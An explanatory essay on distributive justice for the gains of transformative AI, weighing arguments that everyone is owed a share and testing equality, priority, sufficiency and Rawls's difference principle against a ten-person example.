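# Sharing the Benefits of Advanced AI Fairly, and Testing Proposals Against Considered Judgments

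## What would be shared, and who might claim a share

Transformative AI is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. If it arrives, it could make the world far richer, but most of the new wealth could go to the people who own the machines, because the machines would do work that firms now pay people to do. The debate about sharing the benefits of AI is about who should get what share of the gains, and on what grounds. "Gains" here means everything people get from AI that they would otherwise lack: income, cheaper or better goods, and public benefits such as new medicines.

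Industrialisation gives a reason to worry early about who will benefit from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the wealth from factories, steam power and railways went at first to only a few countries and individuals. O'Keefe (2019), who led that project, said in a talk that industrialisation later gave some economies a path out of poverty, and that AI and robots could close that path by removing the need for their workers.

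The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and much-cited statement of the aim in *Superintelligence* (2014). Under his "common good principle", people should develop AI that far exceeds human ability only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom thought that stating the norm early would give it time to take hold, and did not think it ruled out ordinary commercial profit. A conference at Asilomar in California led to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers have since signed. Under Principle 14, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under Principle 15, the prosperity AI creates should "be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Principle 23 stays close to Bostrom's wording and adds that the benefit should not go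 to "one state or organization".

People who like these principles can still disagree about what they require. *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collects reactions to principle 14. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene read it as a decision, made before anyone knows who will hold the technology, to tell whoever ends up with it, "It's not yours." The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that aiming to benefit as many people as possible means judging actions by their total results, which can justify serious harm to a few if enough others gain. None of the principles specifies how much must be shared, so a company could give one dollar to every person alive, keep the rest, and still have benefited all of humanity.

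### The forms the gains take

Some of the gains are financial: profits for AI companies and for the firms that use their products, higher share prices, and rent on chips and data centres. This money goes to the people who own these assets, in proportion to how much they own, so someone who owns no such assets gets none of it.

Cheaper goods benefit people according to what they buy, whether or not they own shares. If AI makes legal advice nearly free, everyone who needs a lawyer gains, though a family that spends its whole income on food and rent may hardly notice. How much of the saving reaches buyers depends on competition. Suppose AI cuts the cost of drawing up a contract from 100 to 10. If many firms offer the service, competition pushes the price down towards 10 and the customer saves about 90. A firm with no rivals might charge 95, so that the customer saves 5 and the firm keeps 85.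 O'Keefe took this second outcome seriously because AI may turn out to be a natural monopoly or oligopoly, a market with room for only one or a few sellers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) suggests that AI companies may be charging little for now in order to grow quickly, so today's low prices are weak evidence against that outcome.

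Access to AI is a good in itself, like access to a tutor or a doctor. It requires an internet connection, which two billion people lack, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026). They expect that sharing advanced AI will require several methods at once, including open publication of research and models, services that are free at the point of use, and provision by states.

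Public benefits, such as a cure or a better storm warning, can spread furthest, because one person's use of knowledge leaves just as much for the next. But whoever controls the knowledge decides whether they spread. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They hid the instrument for more than three generations to protect their business, and other doctors got a similar one only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published an independent design in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other manufacturer use the patent without paying. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

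A tax on profits therefore captures only part of the benefits that could be shared. Requiring companies to publish their models would affect access and prices, and would probably reduce profits.

### Why income would move from workers to owners

Most households live mainly on what they earn from work. The labour share is the part of total income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners for their capital.

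While AI needs a person to operate it, it can make that person more valuable to an employer. Once a machine can do the whole job alone, the employer has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs, and that cost keeps falling. Money that used to go to wages then goes to the owners of the software, computing hardware and robots. Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware and robots to matter most in the long run, because they would be the scarce input and their share of all income would rise towards 100%.

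The shift would raise inequality because labour is spread out by nature and capital is not. Everyone has exactly one brain, and nobody can stockpile brains or inherit them. Capital can pile up without limit and pass from parents to children. A common measure of the difference is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. (The first figure covers income of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to wages.)

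The pattern is clearest in shareholding. In the first quarter of 2026, the poorer half of American households held 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The next 40% held 11.6%, down from 17.2% in 1989 in the same series, and the richest tenth held the remaining 87% or so. Shares made up a record 33% of American wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), which connects the rise with enthusiasm for AI. The top 1% of households held 31.7% of wealth of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). CBS News reported that this was the highest share since the records began in 1989, and roughly equal to the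 combined share of the bottom 90%.

The world as a whole is more unequal still. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the top tenth of people own three-quarters of all wealth and the bottom half own 2%. The top tenth also earn more than everyone else combined. Women receive just over a quarter of the world's labour income. Income also varies widely by region, averaging about €125 a day in North America and Oceania and about €10 in Sub-Saharan Africa.

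The labour share has already been falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that American workers received 52.9% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947, and later revised the number to 52.8%. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000. The Commerce Department, which measures pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, reported 49.6% for the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

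These numbers do not show the effect of AI. The American decline is decades old, and GDN Online attributes it to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reported that the International Labour Organization had found a similar pattern worldwide, with labour income growing five percentage points less than productivity, and had warned that generative AI could push the labour share down further. Direct evidence of AI's effect is more limited, though Growiec and colleagues cite one study of European regions in which AI development lowered the labour share. O'Keefe also cautioned that people have predicted mass unemployment from new machines many times and have so far been wrong. The case for planning ahead rests on what would follow if machines could replace nearly all labour, which no earlier machine could do.

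### Who might claim a share

Developers have the most obvious claim, since they built the models. Investors paid for the chips and data centres and would have borne the loss if the technology had failed. The people whose books, articles, pictures and code were used to train the models also contributed, though nobody asked them. Each person's part is tiny and hard to trace, but the models could not exist without their combined work.

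Workers displaced by AI can claim a share based on what they lose. A bookkeeper replaced by an AI system has just as strong a complaint whether or not she helped build it.

Other claims rest on membership. Citizens of the country that hosts the AI companies can say that their taxes paid for the universities, courts and power lines on which the companies rely. Their government is also best placed to collect a tax. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh go further and argue that everyone alive has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. One person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day, so it matters a great deal whether this argument is right. People in a country without AI companies lose the gains that go to foreign owners. Growiec and colleagues observe that the effect on inequality inside such a country would be the same if autonomous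 AI systems kept the money.

Future people come last on most lists of possible claimants, partly because they cannot vote, sue or strike. But if families pass down ownership, the division that people settle on now will determine what many future people start life with.

These groups overlap. A translator who loses her job to a model may have helped train it with her published work, and may own a few shares in the company that sells it. The claims also compete, since a dollar paid to her as a displaced worker cannot also go to a farmer in Malawi.

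### A world of ten people

An imaginary world of ten people makes the competition easier to see. One owner and six workers live in one country, and three poor people live in another. The figures are yearly incomes, measured by what they can buy, so they already account for cheaper goods.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | 68 | 328 | +260 |
| Each of six workers | 20 | 10 | −10 |
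| Each of three people abroad | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Everyone together | 200 | 400 | +200 |

AI has doubled the world's income, but nine out of ten people have gained nothing from it. The owner's income has risen by 260, made up of the 200 that AI added and 60 that used to be paid as wages. If the workers' only income is wages and the owner's only income is from capital, the labour share of income in their country falls from 64% (120 out of 188) to 15% (60 out of 388).

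The starting point is less unequal than the real world. The owner, who represents a tenth of the population, begins with 34% of all income, while the real top tenth has more than half. A worker begins with five times the income of a person abroad, while the real gap between the richest and poorest regions is about thirteen to one.

### Principles, proposals and considered judgments

A principle is a general rule about which divisions of the gains are fair. One possible principle is that a division is fair if it leaves nobody poorer than they were before AI. A proposal is a concrete arrangement, such as a tax, a fund or a pledge, that would produce some division. In the ten-person world, a government might take 60 a year from the owner and pay 10 to each worker. A considered judgment is a moral judgment that someone makes calmly, with adequate information and no personal stake in the answer.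 An outsider who studied the table might judge it unfair for the world's income to double while its three poorest people get none of the increase.

Under the tax, the owner has 268, each worker is back at 20, and each person abroad still has 4. Nobody is poorer than before, so the proposal satisfies the principle, but the outsider judges it wrong. Anyone who finds both the principle and the judgment convincing has to revise one of them. Philosophers call the resulting agreement reflective equilibrium. The owner's and workers' views of the tax would not count as considered judgments, since all seven have money at stake.

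## Arguments that everyone is owed a share

The three people abroad did not build the AI, and they lost nothing when it arrived. Someone who thinks they should get part of the gains has to explain why. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Both work at Google DeepMind, so their employer would bear part of the duty they argue for.

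"Advanced" here refers to technologies that could change many parts of life and do enormous good if people distribute them well. To benefit "materially," people need more than a chance to buy the technology. Even a free AI doctor does not benefit a village with no internet connection. Indirect benefits count, such as better care at a local clinic or a payment from AI profits.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that in a world like ours everyone has a claim to "something significant", but they do not set an amount. They call the claim "mechanism agnostic", meaning that markets, free services and redistributed profits could all satisfy it. They treat who should govern AI as a separate question. They accept that inventors and investors should earn a fair return, perhaps a larger one than anyone else's, and reject only the idea that a developer has a moral right to the whole benefit.

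### Human rights and essential goods

Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, reprinted in *The Right to Science* (Porsdam and Porsdam Mann), gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Its second paragraph protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their scientific work. *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023) reproduces a draft from December 1945 that makes the same pairing. The draft provided for a "fair return" to inventors but required states to stop patent holders from building monopolies that could shut people out. Neither text gives a rule for deciding how much is fair.

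Gabriel and Kasirzadeh start from the premise that everyone has a right to what a minimally decent life requires, such as food, shelter, health care and schooling. This premise is narrower than the legal text, which they do not rely on because international law also recognises a right to paid holidays. Nobody can supply these basic goods to whole societies today without technology. Where a technology is the only way to supply them, or the best feasible way, people who lack the goods have a claim to the technology. A drug in an epidemic is a clear example. AI rarely meets this condition yet, apart from uses such as forecasting extreme weather, but the decent minimum rises as it becomes possible to provide more. If AI makes good medical advice very cheap, the right to health care could come to include it.

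Philosophers disagree about who has to act. Some think the duty belongs first to a person's own state and, if that state doesn't fulfil it, passes to whoever is most able to help. Others think everyone has the duty directly, with some freedom in how they fulfil it. On both views, AI companies acquire part of the duty if governments do nothing.

This claim ends once everyone has enough. Suppose a decent minimum in the ten-person world costs 6 a year. Raising three people from 4 to 6 would fully satisfy the claim and cost 6 in total, about 2% of the owner's extra 260.

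One difficulty is that a hungry person's need for food would give her just as strong a claim against an owner who had made his money in oil. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology can get around obstacles that hold up other kinds of help. Donors attach conditions to aid, and reforming institutions can take decades, while mobile phones have already improved trade, education and public health in low-income countries. This is a good reason to use AI where it works, but a weaker reason to think that the poor have a special claim on AI profits that they don't have on the profits of other rich companies.

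### Beneficence

Act consequentialism is the view that people must always do whatever has the best results overall. It readily supports sharing, because an extra 10 does much more for someone living on 4 than for someone living on 328. But critics find it too demanding, and Lin's objection about harm to a few also applies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use the weaker premise that people who can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Whoever controls advanced AI can do this by spreading its benefits.

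The duty applies to anyone who can do a lot of good at little sacrifice, including AI developers. It continues even after recipients have enough, since their lives can still get better. But the premise no longer applies once giving becomes a serious sacrifice, which limits how much anyone must give.

Critics can object that advanced AI is extremely expensive to build, so the cost is not small. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that people should measure the cost against the good it does, and that next to the benefits for billions of people it is minor. This reply concedes too much to the consequentialist. If any sacrifice counts as small when the benefit is large enough, the weaker premise becomes almost as demanding as the theory they wanted to avoid. (The philosopher Richard Miller holds that the absolute cost to the giver always matters, whatever others gain.)

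A better answer is that building AI and sharing its benefits have different costs. If the owner gave 10 to each of the other nine people, he would pay 90 and keep 238, three and a half times what he had before AI. The objection then becomes that investors who expect to give away much of their return may not pay for the next system. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that good institutions could reward investors and still spread the benefits widely, but whether they could is a question more for economists than philosophers.

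### Circumstances of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country. Hard work does little to close such gaps. According to the researcher Max Roser, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, it is almost impossible to earn a rich country's average income in a country where output per person is below $1,000 a year.

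Nobody chooses where to be born, and many people think it unfair that some are worse off than others through no fault of their own. Philosophers call this view luck egalitarianism. If fortunate people have a duty to reduce such unfairness, and access to major technologies has a large effect on which countries become rich, then fortunate people should use AI to narrow the gap between themselves and those who are worse off. Some philosophers assign this duty mainly to states, and others extend it to companies and individuals. On this argument, worse-off people who already have enough still have a claim to a share, though the claim weakens as the gap closes.

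A critic can accept every fact here and still deny the duty, because the owner did not put three people in a poor country and their bad luck is not a wrong he did to them. Libertarians make this objection most forcefully, since many of them think others may force a person to pay only if he has violated somebody's rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that fairness matters in ordinary moral life, and that duties of justice can also come from shared institutions. The appeal to ordinary morality will not persuade someone who already rejects the premise, and the appeal to institutions is a separate argument.

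Luck egalitarians can also answer the inventor. They hold that people may keep what they earn through effort and skill, but discovery also involves luck. For example, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after mold happened to contaminate one of his Petri dishes.

### The shared stock of knowledge

AI developers drew on public infrastructure, other people's writing, and centuries of mathematics, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that this creates a debt. Of their five arguments, only this one bases the claim to a share on how people made the technology.

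Part of the debt comes from past scientific work. Science is a joint practice that has run for generations for the common good, and people who take from it should put something back, which they usually do by publishing research. If a technology could do serious harm, publication may be unsafe, and developers could instead provide useful products or spend money on health and education. The rest of the debt is owed to people alive now for their contributions. Teachers, taxpayers, transport workers and miners of rare earths all contribute to AI, and everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something in return. Both parts of the debt remain even if people's needs are met.

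Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), attacked the principle behind such debts, that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme must do their share. He imagined a neighbourhood whose residents set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, with records and stories. One resident has enjoyed some of the broadcasts, and now his turn comes. Nozick thought the resident had no duty to take it, since he never agreed to the scheme and might prefer a free day to a whole year of broadcasts. Nozick also argued that someone who throws books into people's houses cannot then demand payment. For the same reason, he denied that language and institutions inherited from people long dead create a "general floating debt" for society to collect.

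Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the resident benefits passively, whereas AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale to sell what they make from it. The difference is real, but it does not defeat Nozick, who also considered benefits that people choose to take. In another of his examples, the neighbours broadcast philosophy readings on the radio, and he did not think that someone who chose to tune in had to spend a day reading for the others. The listener has a good excuse, since giving up a whole day may be a greater burden than the readings are worth to her. The owner in the ten-person world lacks that excuse because he is 260 better off and could repay a large part of that and still come out far ahead. The size of the developers' benefit is therefore a better answer to Nozick than the fact that they sought it out.

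It is harder to say who should receive the payment. Boole died in 1864, and people alive today inherited his logic just as the developers did. Nozick denied that one group may charge for benefits that somebody else provided. Writers and programmers whose work trained the models have a stronger case, but it supports paying only them. Many other contributors have already received wages, although Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that the wages were fair. They argue that paying everyone is the practical course, since almost everyone contributes and nobody can measure each person's part. That may be sensible policy, but it does not show that a fisher on a remote island contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that a universal claim may need a further premise about common ownership of natural resources.

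Nozick was also asking what people may force each other to do. As Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note, someone can have a duty of fairness that nobody may force them to perform. If the debt for shared knowledge is a duty of this kind, it gives an AI company a reason to pledge part of its profits but does not by itself justify a tax.

### Unjust global economic institutions

Many philosophers think that a country's rules on property, trade and taxes must be fair because officials enforce them and citizens live under them without having chosen them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy is similar. People in different countries cooperate through trade, those who break the rules are punished through treaties and sanctions, and the rules shape the lives of people who never agreed to them.

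Some argue that the global economy is unjust even by modest standards, since 650 million people go hungry and 150 million children have stunted growth. They point to trade rules that protect industries in rich countries, and to rules that let whoever governs a country sell its natural resources. On this view, the duty to repair the damage belongs first to rich states and to those who gain most from global supply chains, but extends to anyone with the power to help. AI companies have this duty both because they are among those who gain most and because they have the power to help. If justice between countries requires only that everyone has enough, people have no further claim once they reach that level. Simon Caney and Charles Beitz think the principles of justice that apply within a country also apply globally, so on their view people can still have a claim beyond that level.

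Sharing the benefits of AI may be the wrong remedy for unfair trade rules. The direct remedy is to make the rules fairer, and the owner in the ten-person world may never have traded with the people abroad. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that governments are not fixing the rules, so others have to do what they can. They also cite a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from joining the world economy. If that happened, AI would add to the injustice as well as offer a way to reduce it. The strength of this argument still depends on how much poverty comes from international rules and how much from bad government at home, which has long been disputed.

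### Compensation for imposed risk

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list further grounds without developing them, including that AI developers expose other people to danger without asking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that the people they judged most vulnerable to AI risks were generally not the ones they held responsible. The experts assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI. Other dangerous industries have mandatory standards and liability rules to address this mismatch, but AI largely lacks them, so the vulnerable have little recourse.

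Nozick saw three ways to treat a risky activity: prohibit it, allow it if those responsible pay the people it actually harms, or allow it if they pay everyone exposed. Paying only the victims is usually much simpler. But no payment can make up for death, so compensating everyone who faces the risk may be the next best thing. He also discussed Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, since everyone gains the same freedom in return. That describes driving reasonably well, but not AI, whose owner endangers nine people who pose no comparable danger to him.

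This argument should appeal to people who reject the others, since it relies on a right not to be harmed and requires no duty to help strangers. But it supports compensation, not a share of the gains. Suppose AI gives each of the nine a 1% chance every year of a loss worth 200. To cover the expected loss, the owner would owe each of them 2 a year, or 18 in total, whether AI earned him 260 or nothing. If he made the AI perfectly safe, he would owe nothing under this argument, however rich he became. And if the danger were grave enough, the right response might be to prohibit the activity rather than require payment for it.

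Lawyers have considered how to compensate people when the cause of the harm is hard to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes substantial scholarly support for schemes that pay AI's victims without proof of fault. It also warns that if the state funds these schemes, the public could cover the losses while companies keep the profits.

### Common ownership of the earth

Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. A farmer who cultivates land owns the value he adds but not the land itself, so he owes the community a "ground-rent". Paine wanted to collect it by taking about a tenth of property when its owner died, and somewhat more if the property went to distant relatives or strangers. The fund would pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Rich people would receive it too, because Paine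 considered it "a right, and not a charity".

In *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, Steiner (2009) applies a similar idea to the whole world. Every manufactured object, including a computer chip, is ultimately made from natural resources, so ownership of the chip can be no more legitimate than ownership of the materials that went into it. People who take more than their share of nature leave less for everyone else, and Steiner thinks they should pay the value of what they hold into a global fund in which everyone has an equal share. He presents this payment as redress for what they took rather than as help for the needy.

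Under this argument, the fisher on the remote island is owed a share whether or not she is poor and whether or not she contributed to science. But the argument covers only the part of the gains that comes from land, minerals, energy and other natural resources. Paine put human inventions in a separate class of property, which he thought could not be divided equally because people do not contribute equally to it. If natural resources account for a tenth of the owner's extra 260, the fund collects 26 and pays 2.6 to each of the ten people, so those abroad go from 4 to 6.6. Natural resources could account for more of the gains if minerals and energy became the main limit on building more computers and robots.

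In an exchange in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), Eric Mack objected that human beliefs and actions determine how much of a resource any piece of the earth is. Sand, for example, is worth nothing to a chip maker until someone discovers a use for it. An equal claim to raw material would then not be an equal claim to its present value. Peter Vallentyne admitted in the same exchange that most people do not share his egalitarian view, but argued that every rule about who may take what from nature needs a justification, including a rule that lets the first taker keep everything. His reply means that both sides must justify their rules, but it does not settle which side is right.

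Supporters of common ownership also disagree about the shares. *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* records a disagreement between its co-authors over whether to divide a global resource fund equally or use it to equalise people's opportunities for a good life. *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (2011) contrasts Steiner's fund with Thomas Pogge's plan for a flat tax on resource use to fund ending poverty. Chris Armstrong's *Natural Resources* rejects equal shares of resource benefits in favour of a more complex set of principles.

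Catholic teaching has a related doctrine, the "universal destination of goods", under which the goods of the earth are meant for everyone. Gardels reports in *Pope Leo* that the pope's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* applies it to knowledge and technology "concentrated in the hands of a few". That would support a much larger claim than Paine's, but his most persuasive point, that nobody made the earth, doesn't apply to AI models, which people made.

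### Whether the arguments are stronger together

Each of the five arguments has a premise that reasonable people reject. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the case is nevertheless robust because all five lead to the same conclusion. How much this agreement strengthens the case depends on whether the arguments can fail separately. Suppose a reader gives each one a 30% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one is sound is about 83%.

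But the arguments are not independent. Those from human rights, beneficence and birth all assume that people have duties to help strangers they have not harmed. Several also assume that when governments fail to act, the duty passes to whoever can. In the extreme case, all five arguments would need the same premise. If the reader gave that premise a 60% chance of being true, the chance that at least one argument succeeds would be 60% of 83%, or about 50%, and adding more arguments that need the premise could never raise it above 60%. Adding an argument with different premises helps more. The arguments from compensation for risk and common ownership, for example, could both succeed even if nobody has a duty to help strangers.

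Agreement is also politically useful, because a human rights lawyer, a consequentialist and a follower of Paine can support the same policy without first settling which of them is right.

Some claimants can also use more of these arguments than others. The people abroad can use all five. A worker living on 10 a year is above the decent minimum of 6, so the argument from essential goods doesn't support a claim for her. Since she was born in the richer country, the argument from birth might require her to pay. She can still appeal to beneficence and shared knowledge, and she has a separate complaint about her lost wages. The case that the poor have a claim is therefore considerably stronger than the case that everyone does.

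All five arguments count against the owner taking the entire increase, but they do not determine how to divide it. Everyone would be materially better off than before AI if the owner kept 155 of the extra 200 and the other nine people received 5 each, but also if all ten received 20 each.

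## Rules for dividing the gains

A principle for dividing the gains works as a procedure for turning facts about people into a division of money. Equal division requires only a head count. A rule based on desert requires information about what each person contributed, and the rule Nozick defended requires the history of every purchase and contract. Each procedure has at least one case where most people reject its answer, and several of these cases have become standard in the debate.

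Suppose first that the government in the ten-person world can move any amount of money from the owner to the others without reducing the total income of 400.

### Equal shares

Strict equality gives each of the ten people 40. But someone who wants to share the benefits of AI equally may mean only the gain of 200, not total income. Splitting the gain equally adds 20 to each person's old income, so the owner gets 88, each worker 40 and each person abroad 24. The income gap between the owner and a person abroad stays at 64, but the owner now has less than four times as much, down from seventeen times.

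The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains that egalitarians must also choose what to equalise and when. If everyone gets an identical bundle, such as the same hours of AI tutoring and AI medical advice, a healthy student and a sick pensioner would both gain by swapping tutoring for medical advice, so most egalitarians equalise money instead. Equalising incomes every year is also very different from handing out equal stakes once, since people who start with equal stakes can soon become very unequal.

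Egalitarians also disagree about what is wrong with inequality. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a world in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Half of all people have lives at level 100 and half at level 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer a world with everyone at 140. Someone who objects only to unfair treatment sees no injustice, because nobody caused the inequality. On this view, the people abroad in the ten-person world have a complaint about inequality only if somebody is responsible for how the gains are divided.

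If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. Suppose a fire destroys the owner's data centres, the old jobs do not come back, and all ten people end up with 4. Seven people are poorer and nobody is richer. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that the fire was not good in any respect. Egalitarians can reply that they also care about how well off people are, so they would regret the fire overall. Parfit did not think this was enough, because they would still have to say that the fire was good in one respect.

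People who object only to unfair treatment avoid the problem. They can hold that the poor have a claim to be made better off but not to have others made worse off. Larry Temkin defends the stronger view in *Egalitarianism defended* (2003), which challenges the assumption that an outcome can be better in some way only if it is better for somebody. Whoever is right, the objection counts against some real policies, such as banning an AI tutor because only some families can afford it.

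### Priority and the greatest total welfare

Parfit suggested that many people who call themselves egalitarians really care about those who are badly off, not about the gap between them and others. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit compared this to breathing at high altitude, which is hard because of the height and would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The priority view therefore gives no reason for levelling down (making better-off people worse off to reduce inequality), since it benefits no one.

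Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, add up everyone's well-being:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀

Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, sets this beside the formula for priority, which puts each number through a function g before adding:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w₁₀)

The function g always rises with well-being, but ever more slowly, so a given improvement adds less the better off a person already is. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, call the "Atkinson" form standard. In this form, g(w) is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of w when γ = 1, and a higher γ gives more priority to the worse off. The Atkinson form needs a scale of well-being with a true zero, so that one life can be twice as good as another.

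If well-being were proportional to income, an extra unit for someone on 4 would count 82 times as much as an extra unit for the owner on 328 at γ = 1, and 6,724 times as much at γ = 2. Parfit offered no way to find the right number and thought people have to use their judgment.

Utilitarians favour giving money to the poor only when it does them more good than it would do richer people, which it usually does. If everyone gets the same well-being from the same income, and each extra unit of money does less good than the last, then utilitarianism, the priority view and strict equality all give ten people 40 each from a fixed total of 400.

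They give different answers when some people benefit less than others from the same resources. Suppose one of the three people abroad has a disability, so that money does her half as much good as it does anyone else. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, giving her 21 and everyone else 42 produces the greatest total. Amartya Sen raised this objection to utilitarianism in the 1970s, and most people find the answer perverse. Parfit took a similar case from Thomas Nagel, who imagined a father choosing between a city where his disabled child could get treatment and a suburb where his healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. A utilitarian therefore has to choose the suburb, while someone who accepts priority can choose the city, though she doesn't have to if the healthy child's gain is large enough.

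Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, attacks priority with his Beverly Hills case. Ten rich people have lives at level 80, and 10,000 super-rich people have lives at level 90. Someone can give fine wine to one group or the other. The rich are worse off, so priority gives each of them some precedence, even if the wine would benefit equal numbers in each group by the same amount. Crisp thinks there is no reason to favour them.

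Crisp's other example is more troubling for AI. Ten people are at welfare level 1 and 15,000 are at level 98. Crisp gives the first step up from level 1 a weight of 100, the next 99, and so on down to 1. Raising the ten people by 50 levels each scores 37,750, but giving each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, worth one level, scores 45,000. With steeper weights, the chocolates would still score higher if enough people got them. AI companies can deliver small conveniences to a billion comfortable people, so a rule that adds up benefits this way could rank a slightly better assistant above ending severe poverty for a much smaller group.

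### Enough for everyone

Crisp concluded that special concern for the worse off should stop at a threshold, the point at which a compassionate and impartial observer would no longer feel that someone was badly off. This is a form of sufficiency. A simple version adds up how far each person falls short of a threshold s and makes the sum as small as possible:

Shortfall = Σ max(0, s − yᵢ), where yᵢ is person i's income

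With a threshold of 15, each worker is short by 5 and each person abroad by 11. Closing the gaps costs 63 and leaves the owner with 265. The rule requires only incomes and the threshold, but the outcome depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set. Raising it from 15 to 20 increases the cost from 63 to 108.

The result also depends on what the rule counts. A government that wants as many people as possible to have enough, and has only 30 to spend, would lift all six workers to 15 and leave the three poorest people at 4. Minimizing the total shortfall avoids this bias toward people near the threshold, but it treats a unit given to someone on 14 as just as urgent as a unit given to someone on 4. Crisp therefore gives priority to the worse off among those below his threshold.

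Giving absolute priority to people below the threshold leads to results that are hard to accept. Crisp describes one person at level 22 and a group at level 26, with the threshold at 25. His principle favours raising the one person to 24 over raising everyone in the group to 100, however large the group is. Crisp accepts this result, but the philosopher Carl Knight does not. Knight argues that absolute priority ignores the size of the benefits, the number of people who receive them, what people deserve, and how goods are distributed above the threshold. He would weigh sufficiency against these considerations.

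*Reflective equilibrium in practice and model selection* (Inoue, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) discusses Nils Holtug's Left-Behind case, which fits transformative AI well. The world economy booms and everyone becomes far richer except one person, who stays exactly at the threshold for having enough. On a simple sufficiency view, nothing is wrong with this outcome. Robert Huseby replies with a second, higher threshold, at which a person is content with her life, and argues that someone so far behind everyone else could hardly be content. This handles the case, but only by making what counts as enough depend on what other people have. As AI made its owner richer, the higher threshold could keep rising, and sufficiency would become hard to distinguish from a concern with inequality.

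### When taxes reduce the total

The assumption of a fixed total has hidden one of the main reasons for inequality, which is that people may produce more if they can keep more. John Rawls built this into the difference principle, the most discussed rule in the field since his *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Inequalities are just only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. As a formula, the rule maximises the smallest income:

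max min(y₁, y₂, …, y₁₀)

Rawls defended the difference principle partly with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own position. In his theory, equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity come first, so a government may not suspend elections or close careers to some people in order to raise the lowest income.

If taxes had no effect on the total, the difference principle would also give everyone 40. Now suppose, for illustration, that the owner's income before tax is 328(1 − t) when the tax rate is t, so that a rate of 25% shrinks it by a quarter. This is not an estimate of how real owners behave. The tax raises 328t(1 − t), which peaks at 82 when t is one half. Added to the 72 that the other nine people already have, this makes 154, enough for a floor of about 17.1 each. The table compares the difference principle with other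 rules under the same assumption, with the money always going to the poorest first.

| Rule | Tax rate | Owner after tax | Each of the other nine | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total income | 0% | 328 | 10 (workers), 4 (abroad) | 400 |
| Floor of 15 | 26% | 180 | 15 | 315 |
| Greatest total welfare | 41% | 113 | 16.8 | 265 |
| Difference principle | 50% | 82 | 17.1 | 236 |
| Strict equality | 79% | 14 | 14 | 140 |

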